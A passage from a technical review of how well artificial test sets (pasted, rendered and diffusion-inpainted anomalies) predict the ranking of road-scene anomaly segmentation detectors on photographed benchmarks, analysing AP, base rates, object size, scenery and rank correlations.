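| Fishyscapes Static, hidden images | – | 82.9 (5.1) | 86.2 (2.4) |

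On the public Lost and Found photographs, the better version has nearly five times the AP of softmax confidence. A detector that had learned only to spot seams couldn't do this, so it must have learned something about the objects or the street from training on pasted patches. AP also rises clearly on StreetHazards, where the objects are rendered.

The false-alarm rates are less encouraging. On StreetHazards, both versions of the outlier head have a much higher FPR95 than softmax confidence, so they give some rendered objects a lower anomaly score than large parts of the ordinary street. On Static, they miss almost nothing. Seams could explain this difference by helping the detector catch pasted objects that it wouldn't otherwise recognise as unfamiliar. But Static's objects are also larger than those in Lost and Found, and Bevandić and colleagues find that their detector works best on large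 objects.

The effect of varying the patch size shows that the detector learned details of the pasting procedure. When trained with patches of one size, it wrongly flags 90% of the inlier pixels in the public photographs at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomaly pixels. Varying the size lowers this to 20%, and Bevandić and colleagues say the change improves detection of small objects. On Static, the same change raises AP by only 3.3 points.

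Multiplying the outlier probability by a softmax-based score raised AP from 21.2% to 30.9% on the hidden photographs but lowered it from 86.2% to 84.0% on the hidden Static set. Bevandić and colleagues explain that softmax confidence reacts to object edges and so helps with small objects. The softmax score also comes from the output that they don't train on the pasted patches, so it may depend less on seams.

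None of these tests isolates how pasting outliers during training affects the detection of photographed objects. The network without outlier training was never trained on ImageNet pictures as outliers, and Bevandić and colleagues report only WD-Pascal and WD-LSUN results for the version trained on whole outlier images. The tenfold gain from pasting was therefore measured only on pasted animals.

### Matching the style before pasting

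Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, came closer to a controlled experiment, although they changed the training images and not the test images. They observed that objects from COCO look different from Cityscapes streets because different cameras took the pictures. A network can learn to rely on this difference in style during training, but this fails on a real road, where one camera records both the object and the street.

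To remove the shortcut, they redraw each COCO object in the style of Cityscapes before pasting it. A generative model trained only on Cityscapes separates a picture's content from its style, and they combine the object's content with the style of a street image. They paste the result at a random position and fine-tune only the last layer of a DeepLab-v3+ network, so its accuracy on the known classes doesn't change.

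They fine-tuned the network with and without the redrawing step and compared the results on the public photographs of Lost and Found. The table shows five ways of turning the logits into an anomaly score.

| Anomaly score | AP, plain pasting | AP, style matched | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.3 | 51.2 | 18.8 |
| Entropy | 47.1 | 63.5 | 16.4 |
| MaxLogit | 51.8 | 67.4 | 15.6 |
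| Energy | 52.3 | 69.9 | 17.6 |
| Largest minus smallest logit | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 |

FPR95 also falls, by about 3 points for every score. The gains in AP were measured on unedited photographs and are several times larger than the variation between training seeds that the PEBAL paper found on these images. This is good evidence that the network had learned something from plain pasting that doesn't carry over to real objects.

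Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing the shortcut. But Lost and Found was recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so redrawing the objects in Cityscapes style also makes them look more like the photographed objects in the test. The detector may have improved because it trained on objects in the test's camera style, even if it had not relied on the difference in style before.

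Results on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 photographs from the internet, are compatible with this explanation. With the larger WideResNet38 network and the energy score, the detector by Zhang and colleagues beats PEBAL by 12 points on Lost and Found (70.9% against 58.8%), but by only 1.3 points on Road Anomaly (46.4% against 45.1%). With the other two scores they tried on Road Anomaly, its AP is lower than PEBAL's. PEBAL also uses a different training loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar scenery in Road Anomaly is the main obstacle, and show false alarms on fences unlike those in Cityscapes.

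Zhang and colleagues don't report results on Static, which could help decide between the explanations. If the network had been using the difference in style as a shortcut, plain pasting should hurt its performance much less on Static, where the objects also come from another collection of photographs. Style matching also leaves other cues, such as missing shadows and implausible positions, and they say that a gap remains between synthetic and real objects.

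Pasting objects into street scenes is still a common way to train detectors. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines COCO objects with Cityscapes streets, as PEBAL did in 2021. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that such images lack realism and make a network prone to overfitting. *ClimaOoD* (2025) offers more than 10,000 images with consistently placed objects and varied weather, and reports that training on them improves both precision and recall. Because the placement and weather change as well as the look of the objects, the gain can't show how much older detectors depended on traces of editing.

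## What else differed between the artificial and the photographed test sets?

The objects pasted into Fishyscapes Static have traces of editing, and they also differ from the objects photographed for Fishyscapes Lost and Found in size, position, the streets around them and the share of the image they cover. Such differences can change the ranking of detectors even between two sets of photographs. For the ten detectors with scores on both RoadAnomaly21 and Lost and Found, the two rankings by AP have a correlation of only 0.44, compared with 0.45 to 0.66 between Static and Lost and Found.

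Critics of artificial test sets have mostly objected to how the images look. Chan and colleagues write that the synthetic images in Fishyscapes and StreetHazards are neither realistic nor representative of what can happen on a road. They ran their detectors only on photographs, so they did not measure how much this matters. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, raise a similar objection to rendered images, but they also argue that the usual benchmarks can't separate the effects of scenery, lighting and object size. To separate these effects, they introduced ISSU in 2025, a photographed set from Indian roads with 980 still images for testing and 1,140 labelled video frames from a cheaper dashboard camera.

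| Test set | Anomalies | Anomalous share of scored pixels | Average object, share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | pasted | 2.5% | about 2.1% |
| StreetHazards | rendered | 1.0% | – |
| Lost and Found, public images | photographed | 0.28% | 0.13% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | photographed | 14.4% | 4.12% |
| BDD-Anomaly | photographed | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| ISSU, still images | photographed | 2.4% | – |
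| ISSU, video frames | photographed | 1.4% | – |

The object size for Static assumes one object per image. The photographed sets differ from each other at least as much as Static differs from any of them.

### Object size

The average object in the public Lost and Found images covers about 2,700 pixels, the area of a square 52 pixels wide. For Static, the equivalent square is about 210 pixels wide. Many networks compute one feature vector for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so the average object spans about three patches in each direction in Lost and Found and about thirteen in Static.

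Chan and colleagues sorted the objects in their photographs into eight size groups. Detectors generally covered larger objects better and completely missed fewer of them. This explains the lower scores on small objects, but it doesn't by itself explain why detectors would rank differently.

Laskar and colleagues found evidence that object size can also change the ranking. They divided the ISSU objects into four size groups and computed an F1 score for each, counting whole objects rather than pixels. The score falls with every missed object and false detection. PixOOD scores each pixel separately, while EAM and RbA score whole regions that the network proposes. The table shows the results on the still images.

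| Detector | Smallest objects | Small | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 22.4 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 20.3 |
| EAM | 17.2 | 39.7 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| RbA | 11.9 | 32.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |

PixOOD is the best of the three on the two smaller groups and the worst on the two larger ones. The largest group starts at a width of about 112 pixels, so it would include a typical Static object. A team's choice of method would therefore depend on the object sizes it tested, even though all the images are photographs. On the video frames, PixOOD is again last on the largest objects, by more than 30 points.

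Three detectors can't show how often this happens. But the difference between Static and Lost and Found is in the range where it does.

### Base rate

Small objects also lower the base rate, and with it AP, even if a detector works equally well on both sets. Precision follows from the recall (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate π:

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)).

Take a detector that finds 80% of the anomaly pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the inliers. On Static, where π is 2.5%, its precision is

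0.8 × 0.025 / (0.8 × 0.025 + 0.01 × 0.975) ≈ 67%.

On Lost and Found, where π is 0.3%, it is

0.8 × 0.003 / (0.8 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 0.997) ≈ 19%.

The same detector would have a precision of 93% on RoadAnomaly21. Its error rates are the same on all three sets, but Lost and Found has far fewer anomaly pixels, so false alarms make up a larger share of the pixels the detector flags there.

This lowers the AP of every detector but doesn't always change their order. If one detector has a lower false positive rate than another at every recall, its precision is higher at every recall, whatever the base rate, so its AP is higher on both sets. The order can change only if one detector has fewer false alarms at low recall and the other has fewer at high recall.

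A low base rate favours detectors that almost never give their highest scores to ordinary pixels. In an invented example on Static, detector A finds the first half of the anomaly pixels at a precision of 90% and the second half at 10%, while detector B has a precision of 55% for both halves. B has the higher AP, 55% against 50%. At the lower base rate of Lost and Found, A's precisions fall to 51% and 1%, and B's falls to 13%. A now has the higher AP, 26% against 13%, although neither detector has changed.

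The conversion also gives a way to check how much of the gap the base rate could explain. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π).

Moving from Static to Lost and Found therefore divides the odds by about 8.5 at every recall. AP is an average of precisions, and for a given AP on Static, it falls most if the precision is the same at every recall, as for detector B. So converting the AP as if it were a single precision gives the lowest AP on Lost and Found that the change in base rate alone could cause. The table applies this conversion to the 2019 results of Blum and colleagues.

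| Detector | AP on Static | Lowest AP from base rate alone | AP on Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density, minimum NLL | 62.1 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Embedding density, logistic regression | 57.2 | 13.6 | 4.7 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Void classifier | 45.0 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| kNN, density | 44.0 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Embedding density, single layer | 40.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3 | 5.1 | 34.3 |
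| Void training, maximum entropy | 27.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| kNN, relative class density | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Softmax maximum probability | 12.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The lower base rate could account for the whole drop in AP of the void classifier and the two softmax detectors, and for practically all of Bayesian DeepLab's. It can't account for the whole drop of the five embedding detectors, whose AP fell to between a quarter and a half of the lowest value the base rate alone could produce. Something else lowered their AP on the photographs, and they are also the detectors that lost AP when the blending improved. Dirichlet DeepLab's AP rose, although a lower base rate can only reduce AP, so it must have separated anomalies from the street better on the photographs than on the pasted images.

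The base rate also distorts comparisons between photographed sets. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, six of the ten detectors do worse on Lost and Found than on RoadAnomaly21 by AP, but better by FPR95, which measures false alarms.

### Position in the image

Objects in Static can be almost anywhere in the image, while those in Lost and Found are mostly near the centre. In RoadAnomaly21 they can also be anywhere, but in RoadObstacle21, the second photographed set by Chan and colleagues, they always lie on the road.

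Position could matter because a network learns what usually appears where. A detector might easily find a sofa in the sky but miss the same sofa on the road, or the reverse. A detector that gives higher anomaly scores in the middle of the image would also do better on Lost and Found without recognising anything. None of these tests changed only an object's position, so the size of the effect is unknown.

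### Scenery unlike the training city

Static and the training images both use streets from Cityscapes, but Lost and Found doesn't. Blum and colleagues attribute the low scores on Lost and Found to its very small objects and unfamiliar scenery. In their example images, detectors such as the void classifier raise many false alarms where the scene looks different from Cityscapes, and the segmentation network makes mistakes on ordinary classes in the same places. Dirichlet DeepLab seemed to tell new scenery from anomalies, which fits its rise in the table above.

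This account rests on a few example images. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, consider Lost and Found too similar to Cityscapes, and use this to explain why the Mahalanobis detector, which models the features of the Cityscapes classes, does well on it. The two views are compatible, since Lost and Found is less similar to Cityscapes than Static is, but much more similar than photographs from all over the world.

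A comparison of two obstacle sets isolates the effect of scenery better. Chan and colleagues scored eleven detectors on RoadObstacle21 and on the original Lost and Found test images without the known classes. In both sets, only the road area is scored and the objects are of similar size, but RoadObstacle21 includes gravel, bricks, cracked asphalt and wet roads in the sun. The correlation between the two AP rankings is 0.67. The embedding density detector ranks fourth on Lost and Found, with an AP of 61.7%, and last on RoadObstacle21, with 0.8%. Without that detector, the correlation is 0.90.

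Results also differ between road surfaces. The Mahalanobis detector has an AP of 84.7% on grey asphalt and 13.9% on wet road with reflections, so a test recorded on only one of these surfaces would give a misleading idea of its overall quality.

Laskar and colleagues trained each of four detectors twice, once on Indian roads and once on Cityscapes, and tested both versions on the same ISSU photographs. The table gives AP on the still images, computed only within the road area.

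| Detector | Trained on Indian roads | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| RbA, with outlier data | 95.8 | 76.1 |
| UNO | 94.0 | 66.3 |
| PixOOD | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| RbA, without outlier data | 92.7 | 62.4 |

PixOOD moves from third place to first only because the others lose 20 to 30 points on unfamiliar streets. For UNO, which combines uncertainty with a learned outlier class, FPR95 over the whole scene rises from 3.0% to 92.9%. A test set made by pasting objects into Cityscapes streets cannot reveal this weakness, however well the objects are blended, but one that uses unfamiliar streets, as WD-Pascal does, would at least test for it.

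### Kinds of object and rules for labelling them

Half of the object classes in Static are animals. In RoadAnomaly21, 59 of the 100 images show only animals and 23 show only vehicles, such as jet skis and carriages.

Chan and colleagues report separate scores for animals, vehicles and other objects. The AP ranking of the ten detectors on animals correlates at 0.86 with the ranking on vehicles and at 0.76 with the ranking on other objects, though only 11 images show other objects. The same detector ranks first in all three groups. Within one set of photographs, the kind of object therefore affects the ranking less than a new road surface or camera position might.

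The type of object affects the scores more. The top-scoring method, maximized entropy, trains the network to be as uncertain as possible on images from COCO, which include many animals. Its AP is 92.2% on animals, 79.0% on vehicles and 51.6% on other objects. Detectors trained on COCO may have a similar advantage on the animals in Static.

Test sets also differ in what counts as an anomaly. Chan and colleagues include rickshaws among their anomalous vehicles, while Laskar and colleagues leave auto-rickshaws out of the scoring because they are common in India. A detector therefore gets credit for flagging one only on the first set. Deep potholes are anomalies in ISSU, but in RoadObstacle21, parts of the road that only look different count as ordinary road. Chan and colleagues didn't use BDD-Anomaly because they found labelling mistakes in it and because its anomalies are known classes for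 any network trained on Cityscapes.

The choice of which ordinary pixels to score has an even larger effect. Laskar and colleagues scored eleven detector variants on ISSU images twice, first on the whole scene and then on the road alone. The anomalies and the detectors' outputs stayed the same. The correlation between the two AP rankings is 0.82 on the still images but only 0.39 on the video frames. There, PixOOD ranks ninth on the whole scene, with an AP of 6.2%, and first on the road alone, with 83.1%. Most of its false alarms are apparently on buildings, shops and other things beside the road.

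A car needs to know about both, but a false alarm on a shop front matters less than one in the lane ahead. Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things, and Static, which scores nearly the whole image, measures only one of them.

### How well do photographed sets agree?

Sets of photographs also differ from one another in all these ways, so how well they agree with each other is the fair standard for judging pasted and rendered sets. The table shows AP on RoadAnomaly21 and on the public Lost and Found images for the ten detectors that Chan and colleagues tested. ODIN is softmax confidence after a small change to the input image, and the ensemble score is how much several networks disagree.

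| Detector | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | Rank | AP, Lost and Found | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 1 | 44.3 | 2 | 1 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 2 | 64.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 3 | 5.1 | 9 | 36 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 4 | 8.9 | 7 | 9 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 5 | 11.7 | 6 | 1 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 6 | 15.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 7 | 14.4 | 5 | 4 |
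| Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 8 | 5.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 9 | 32.9 | 3 | 36 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |

The squared rank differences sum to 92, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 92) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.44.

Two unrelated rankings would agree this well about one time in ten. The correlation is 0.35 by FPR95 and 0.38 by the score that counts connected regions, so ignoring object size in the metric doesn't improve the agreement. The Mahalanobis and image resynthesis detectors cause most of the disagreement, and without them the correlation by AP is 0.76.

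A detector chosen on one set of photographs can also score far below the best detector on another. On Lost and Found, the winner from RoadAnomaly21 is 20.6 points behind the best detector. On RoadAnomaly21, the winner from Lost and Found is 29.1 points behind. The winner on Static was 12 to 30 points behind the best detector on the hidden Lost and Found images.

ISSU's results can't be added to this table because Laskar and colleagues tested newer detectors. But ISSU's still images and video frames are two photographed sets from one country, recorded with different cameras.

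| Pair of photographed sets | Detectors | ρ by AP | ρ by FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 and Lost and Found | 10 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| RoadObstacle21 and Lost and Found, road only | 11 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| ISSU stills and video, whole scene | 11 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| ISSU stills and video, road only | 11 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The correlations of 0.45 to 0.66 between Static and Lost and Found lie within the range of the AP column, so ordinary disagreement between test sets could in principle account for all of the mismatch in rankings. But pasting may still have contributed. With only ten or eleven detectors, each correlation is very imprecise (for 0.44, the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.85), and the detectors compared differ from one pair of test sets to the next. RoadAnomaly21 and Lost and Found are also an extreme pair, because the average object is about thirty times larger in one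 than in the other. The losses of the embedding detectors after June 2019 suggest that editing played some part.

StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly have almost the same base rate, about 1%. This may be one reason the AP rankings on the two sets agreed so well in the larger comparison, besides the detectors tested being closely related.

Separating the causes would require pairs of images that differ in only one respect. A team could photograph an object on a road, remove it, and photograph the empty road from the same spot. It could then paste a cut-out of the same object, taken from another photograph, into the empty scene at the same place and size. Both images would have the same base rate, scenery, object and labels, so any change in the ranking would come from the editing. Repeating this with larger objects, other positions or other streets would show the effect of each. The team would also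 need two independent sets of photographs, made to the same rules, to measure how much rankings vary without editing.

Part of this is possible with existing images. Recall and false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, so anyone who has a detector's pixel scores can recompute AP for every test set at one agreed base rate π. They can also report AP separately for small and large objects, and for the road and the whole scene.

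## Do generated anomalies predict real results better?

They may, but the evidence is thin and partly contradictory. In the largest study, the scores of 40 segmentation networks on generated anomalies had a Pearson correlation of about 0.8 with their scores on the web photographs of RoadAnomaly21. In a smaller comparison, generated objects predicted real results better than the pasted ones in Fishyscapes Static. But the detector that ranks first on three of four photographed sets ranks last on ClimaOoD, a newer generated set.

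### Drawing an object into a photograph

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps, guided by a text prompt. In inpainting, the model does this only inside a chosen region of an existing photograph, so the new object has to fit the pixels around it.

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) applied this to Cityscapes photographs. They picked a random square box, 256 to 512 pixels wide, in the lower three quarters of the image. They cut out a larger square around it, resized this to 512 by 512 pixels, and filled the inner box with noise. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, replaced the noise with one of 42 objects named in the prompt, such as an elephant or a bathtub. They pasted the square back, then added a little noise and used the model to remove it,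 which hid the edge of the box.

A generated object has no outline to use as its label, so Loiseau and colleagues run Grounded Segment Anything, a program that outlines whatever a text prompt names, on the generated square.

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, take more care over position. Their pipeline, POC, first uses the same outlining program to find the road, and places every object there except birds. They asked people to compare pairs of images, one with a guided position and one with a random position. People found the guided version more realistic in 43% of the pairs and the random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest.

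POC also discards an image if the outlining program can't find the requested object in it, because the generator has probably failed to draw one. This filter is necessary, but it may make the test easier. It also removes objects that look too strange for the program to recognize, and these may be the hardest for a detector too.

### Fewer seams, but new defects

Inpainting avoids much of what critics disliked about pasting. De Jorge and colleagues observe that the generator adapts the object's lighting to the scene, most visibly in night images, and can add shadows and reflections. The object is not copied from another camera's image, and adding a new kind of object requires only a new prompt.

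The generator also changes pixels that should stay the same, such as road texture or lane markings. POC therefore restores the original photograph outside the object, using the same kind of soft-edged blending as Fishyscapes. This keeps a shadow directly under the object, but presumably cuts off a long one.

De Jorge and colleagues also tried a second pass of a generator over the whole image. In 25% of comparisons it clearly made the image less realistic, for instance by turning a legible shop sign into nonsense, and people preferred it in only 4%. Loiseau and colleagues, by contrast, consider their own second pass important, though they implement it differently.

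Generated objects can still be the wrong size. Loiseau and colleagues choose the size of the box independently of its position, so an object far down the road can be as large as one next to the car. In POC, the generator makes a bird smaller than a rubbish bin, but its objects tend to fill the box. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the generator a three-dimensional box in the scene, which fixes the object's position and scale.

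Inaccurate masks can greatly increase FPR95. Suppose a generated dog covers 10,000 pixels and the automatic mask also includes 700 pixels of surrounding road, a band less than two pixels wide if the dog were square. A detector that flags exactly the dog then has a recall of 93.5%. To reach 95%, it must flag some road as well, and if it gives all road pixels the same low score, its FPR95 is close to 100%, although its AP stays above 93%. Ignoring a thin border around each object during scoring would prevent this.

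A better image generator doesn't necessarily make a better anomaly test, because the test needs objects that don't fit the scene. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), which is about objects in implausible settings, reports that newer models such as Flux and Qwen Image are better at drawing objects that fit the scene but tend to be worse at drawing ones that don't. They also offer less precise control over the inpainted region.

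*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* uses a diffusion model to generate objects, then pastes them into street images. This increases the variety of objects, but the pasted objects don't adapt to the street around them.

### Forty networks and two scores

Loiseau and colleagues collected 40 public segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes. They computed two anomaly scores from each network's output, entropy and MaxLogit, and compared the results on their generated images with those on RoadAnomaly21, using FPR95, AUROC and two versions of AP.

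Pearson's correlation was about 0.8 for all the metrics and both anomaly scores. It measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. Because it takes the size of the gaps between scores into account, it can differ a lot from the rank correlations in earlier sections. Treating the 40 networks as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.9, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of the networks are versions of the same design (SegFormer alone accounts for eight).

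The correlation has a narrower scope than the Fishyscapes tables. The 40 networks differ in design and size, but the detection method is always entropy or MaxLogit. The study can therefore show that networks that do well on generated anomalies usually do well on photographed ones, but not whether different kinds of detector rank in the same order on both. It didn't include the detectors whose rankings changed most between pasted and photographed objects, such as embedding density and Dirichlet networks.

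It also lacks a baseline. A good network may do well on any anomaly test, in which case pasted objects might have given a similar correlation. Loiseau and colleagues checked for this with weather and scenery, but not with anomalies.

That other part, which is easy to confuse with the anomaly result, contains no unknown objects. The team generated whole street scenes in fog, rain and snow, at night, and in India, and measured how accurately the networks labelled the known classes. Accuracy on these scenes correlated with accuracy on real photographs of the same conditions at 0.71 to 0.86. For night scenes, the correlation was more than double that from ordinary Cityscapes images, but for fog the ordinary images did just as well (0.78 against 0.77).

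Matching object sizes probably helped the anomaly correlation. The boxes cover 3% to 12.5% of the image, and the team chose RoadAnomaly21 for comparison because its objects are about as large. The study therefore provides little evidence about debris as small as that in Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

The second is that people picked the 656 best-looking images from the 23,040 the pipeline produced, dropping those with odd colours or incomplete animals. The correlation of 0.8 comes from these selected images, fewer than 3% of the total. It was lower with all the images, though Loiseau and colleagues still consider it acceptable.

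The networks' entropy on the anomaly pixels alone had a correlation of 0.94 between generated and photographed objects, with or without selection. This measure ignores false alarms on the street. The correlation was lower when the background was included, perhaps because the generated images all have Cityscapes backgrounds and the photographs don't.

Loiseau and colleagues also inpainted ordinary cars as a control, like the blended inliers in Fishyscapes Web. The networks reacted to generated cars much as they did to real cars, and very differently to generated anomalies. This is a better control than the pasted cars, because the generated cars come from the same model as the anomalies. It shows that these networks weren't simply reacting to the generator's texture. A detector trained on generated outliers might do so, but the check didn't include any such detectors.

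### The BRAVO challenge

The 656 selected images became part of a public competition. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for nearly 100 submissions on six sets of images, including these inpainted objects and the photographs of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The submissions' scores on those two sets had a correlation of 0.69. Scores on the photographs correlated weakly or not at all with scores on most of the other sets, such as fog, snow and lens flare (between −0.04 and 0.37), so the inpainted objects were by far the best predictor of results on the photographs.

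The 0.69 is hard to interpret, though, because the two scores measure different things. The score on the photographs depends only on how well a submission detects unknown objects, while the score on the inpainted images also includes how accurately the submission labels the ordinary street and how reliable its confidence is.

One team's seven variants, listed in the table, show the effect. Six of them use DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, in different sizes. "Linear" and "Mask2Former" are two ways of turning the network's features into class labels.

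| Variant | Photographed objects | Rank | Inpainted objects, mixed score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant, Mask2Former | 94.4 | 1 | 64.3 | 6 |
| Large, linear, small patches | 89.9 | 2 | 76.7 | 1 |
| Large, linear | 89.3 | 3 | 75.1 | 2 |
| Giant, linear | 88.2 | 4 | 74.7 | 3 |
| Base, linear | 87.9 | 5 | 74.0 | 4 |
| Small, linear | 83.1 | 6 | 68.6 | 5 |
| Small, older pretraining, linear | 50.1 | 7 | 58.5 | 7 |

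The rank correlation is 0.46, and without the Mask2Former variant it would be 1. A developer who relied on the inpainted images would have rejected the variant that is best at finding photographed anomalies.

The mismatch probably comes from the mixed score rather than the inpainted objects. The Mask2Former variant has the best detection score averaged over the two sets, 92.1, but its confidence on ordinary street pixels is poor. If that average is about halfway between its scores on the two sets, the variant would score about 90 for detection on the inpainted objects, ahead of the others. The same rough estimate puts all seven variants in exactly the order found on the photographs. This would be much better evidence for generated anomalies than the published 0.69, but it rests on an approximation, and the variants are closely related.

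### Generated and pasted objects, compared on the same detectors

de Jorge and colleagues report no correlation with photographed sets. They do give results on their generated sets, on Fishyscapes Static and on photographs for the same detectors, which makes a direct comparison possible.

Their list of 25 anomalies includes rubbish bags, dumped sofas, dogs and crocodiles. They also inpainted ordinary cars, people and bicycles as a control. They tested four versions of each detector. One was trained without outliers, and the other three were trained on different outliers: pasted COCO objects, the same COCO classes generated with POC, and the 25 test classes generated with POC.

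The table shows how closely the ranking of the eight versions of Mask2Anomaly and RPL on each artificial set matches their ranking on four photographed sets. The versions are ranked by best F1 score, which combines precision and recall at the threshold that gives the highest score. Both artificial sets use Cityscapes streets.

| Photographed set | ρ with generated objects (POC) | ρ with pasted objects (Static) |
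|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Road Anomaly | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 0.74 | −0.12 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

The clearest sign that generated anomalies can predict real results better than pasted ones comes from comparing Mask2Anomaly with RPL. Every outlier-trained version of Mask2Anomaly beats every outlier-trained version of RPL on the generated set and on all four photographed sets, but the reverse is true on Static, which uses pasted objects. A team choosing between these two detectors would therefore have picked the right one using the generated set but not using Static. However, the eight versions amount to little more than a single comparison between two detectors.

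The AP results are more mixed. For seven of the eight versions, the generated set again correlates better with Road Anomaly (0.96 against 0.43) and RoadObstacle21 (0.82 against 0.29). For Lost and Found, both artificial sets have the same correlation, 0.68.

With POC, researchers can also measure the effect of scenery separately from that of the objects, which is rarely possible with photographs. De Jorge and colleagues added the same 25 kinds of object to Cityscapes, to Indian streets and to streets in bad weather. Mask2Anomaly, trained on pasted COCO objects, had an AP of 93.9% on Cityscapes, 85.5% on the Indian streets and 72.8% in bad weather. Since the kinds of object stayed the same, most of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar streets and weather.

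### ClimaOoD

*ClimaOoD* generates the street as well as the object. Its test set has 1,200 images with 93 kinds of anomaly across six weather conditions and six types of location, from city streets to tunnels. The anomalies stand on or near the road, and a rule scales them by their distance from the camera.

The paper reports Pearson correlations with RoadAnomaly21 of 0.86 for entropy and 0.87 for MaxLogit. These fall to 0.77 and 0.79 without the rule for size, and to 0.72 and 0.74 with an older version of Stable Diffusion. The paper doesn't state how many networks the correlations cover. The correlations seem to describe the networks' uncertainty, not their AP.

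A direct comparison of AP looks much worse. The paper reports AP for four detectors on ClimaOoD and on four photographed sets. The ClimaOoD column averages the paper's results over 12 combinations of location and weather (clear or adverse). The paper's own averages differ by up to two points, but the order is the same.

| Detector | ClimaOoD | Lost and Found | Road Anomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
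|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 79.1 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| RPL | 78.2 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.2 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| RbA | 49.0 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |
| ρ with ClimaOoD | – | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

None of the correlations is positive. RbA is the best detector on three of the photographed sets and the worst on ClimaOoD, 30 points behind UNO. Choosing UNO would lower AP by at most five points on the first three photographed sets but by 18 points on RoadObstacle21.

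Four detectors are too few to show that ClimaOoD is misleading in general, but this is the same kind of failure as with pasted objects, and the high Pearson correlations in the paper did not reveal it. The reason for RbA's low score is unclear. Unlike POC, ClimaOoD has generated streets too, so a detector could lose points on the background without missing the objects.

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on a related task, finding road debris in drone images. Four general vision models all scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, but ranked in the same order on both. When the researchers repeatedly drew 76 of the 200 synthetic images at random, the best model always ranked first, but the full order matched the order on real images in only 71% of the draws. A small generated set may therefore be enough to identify a clearly best model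 but not to rank the others.

### Good training data and a valid test

Papers on generated anomalies often report that training on them improves detectors. This doesn't show that they work as test data, because even unrealistic images are useful for training if they make the detector better at finding real objects. For testing, the detectors that do well on generated images must also do well on real objects.

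*ClimaOoD* gives good evidence that its images are useful for training, but poor evidence that results on them predict results on photographs. Training the four detectors on its images instead of their original outliers raised AP in 14 of 16 comparisons on photographs, by 2.9 points on average. But the detectors' ranking on its test images has no positive correlation with their ranking on any of the photographed sets, even with the photograph scores from after training on ClimaOoD.

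Loiseau and colleagues found a similar difference. Test results on the 656 selected images agreed better with results on photographs than those on the full set did, but selection made almost no difference in training. RbA's AP on RoadAnomaly21 was 78.4% without outlier training, 84.9% after training on the selected images, 84.8% after training on all of them, and 85.3% after training on pasted COCO objects.

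Training on generated outliers works better than training on pasted ones for some test photographs but not for others. De Jorge and colleagues trained each detector on outliers from the same COCO classes, once with pasted objects and once with objects generated by POC. The table gives the average precision (AP).

| Detector | Lost and Found, pasted | Lost and Found, generated | RoadAnomaly21, pasted | RoadAnomaly21, generated |
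|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 64.5 | 73.0 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| RPL | 58.4 | 69.2 | 78.3 | 68.0 |
| RbA | 70.9 | 78.9 | 91.1 | 89.4 |

Generated outliers improve all three detectors' results by 8 to 11 points on Lost and Found but worsen them on RoadAnomaly21. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar scenery in RoadAnomaly21 limits the benefit of more realistic objects.

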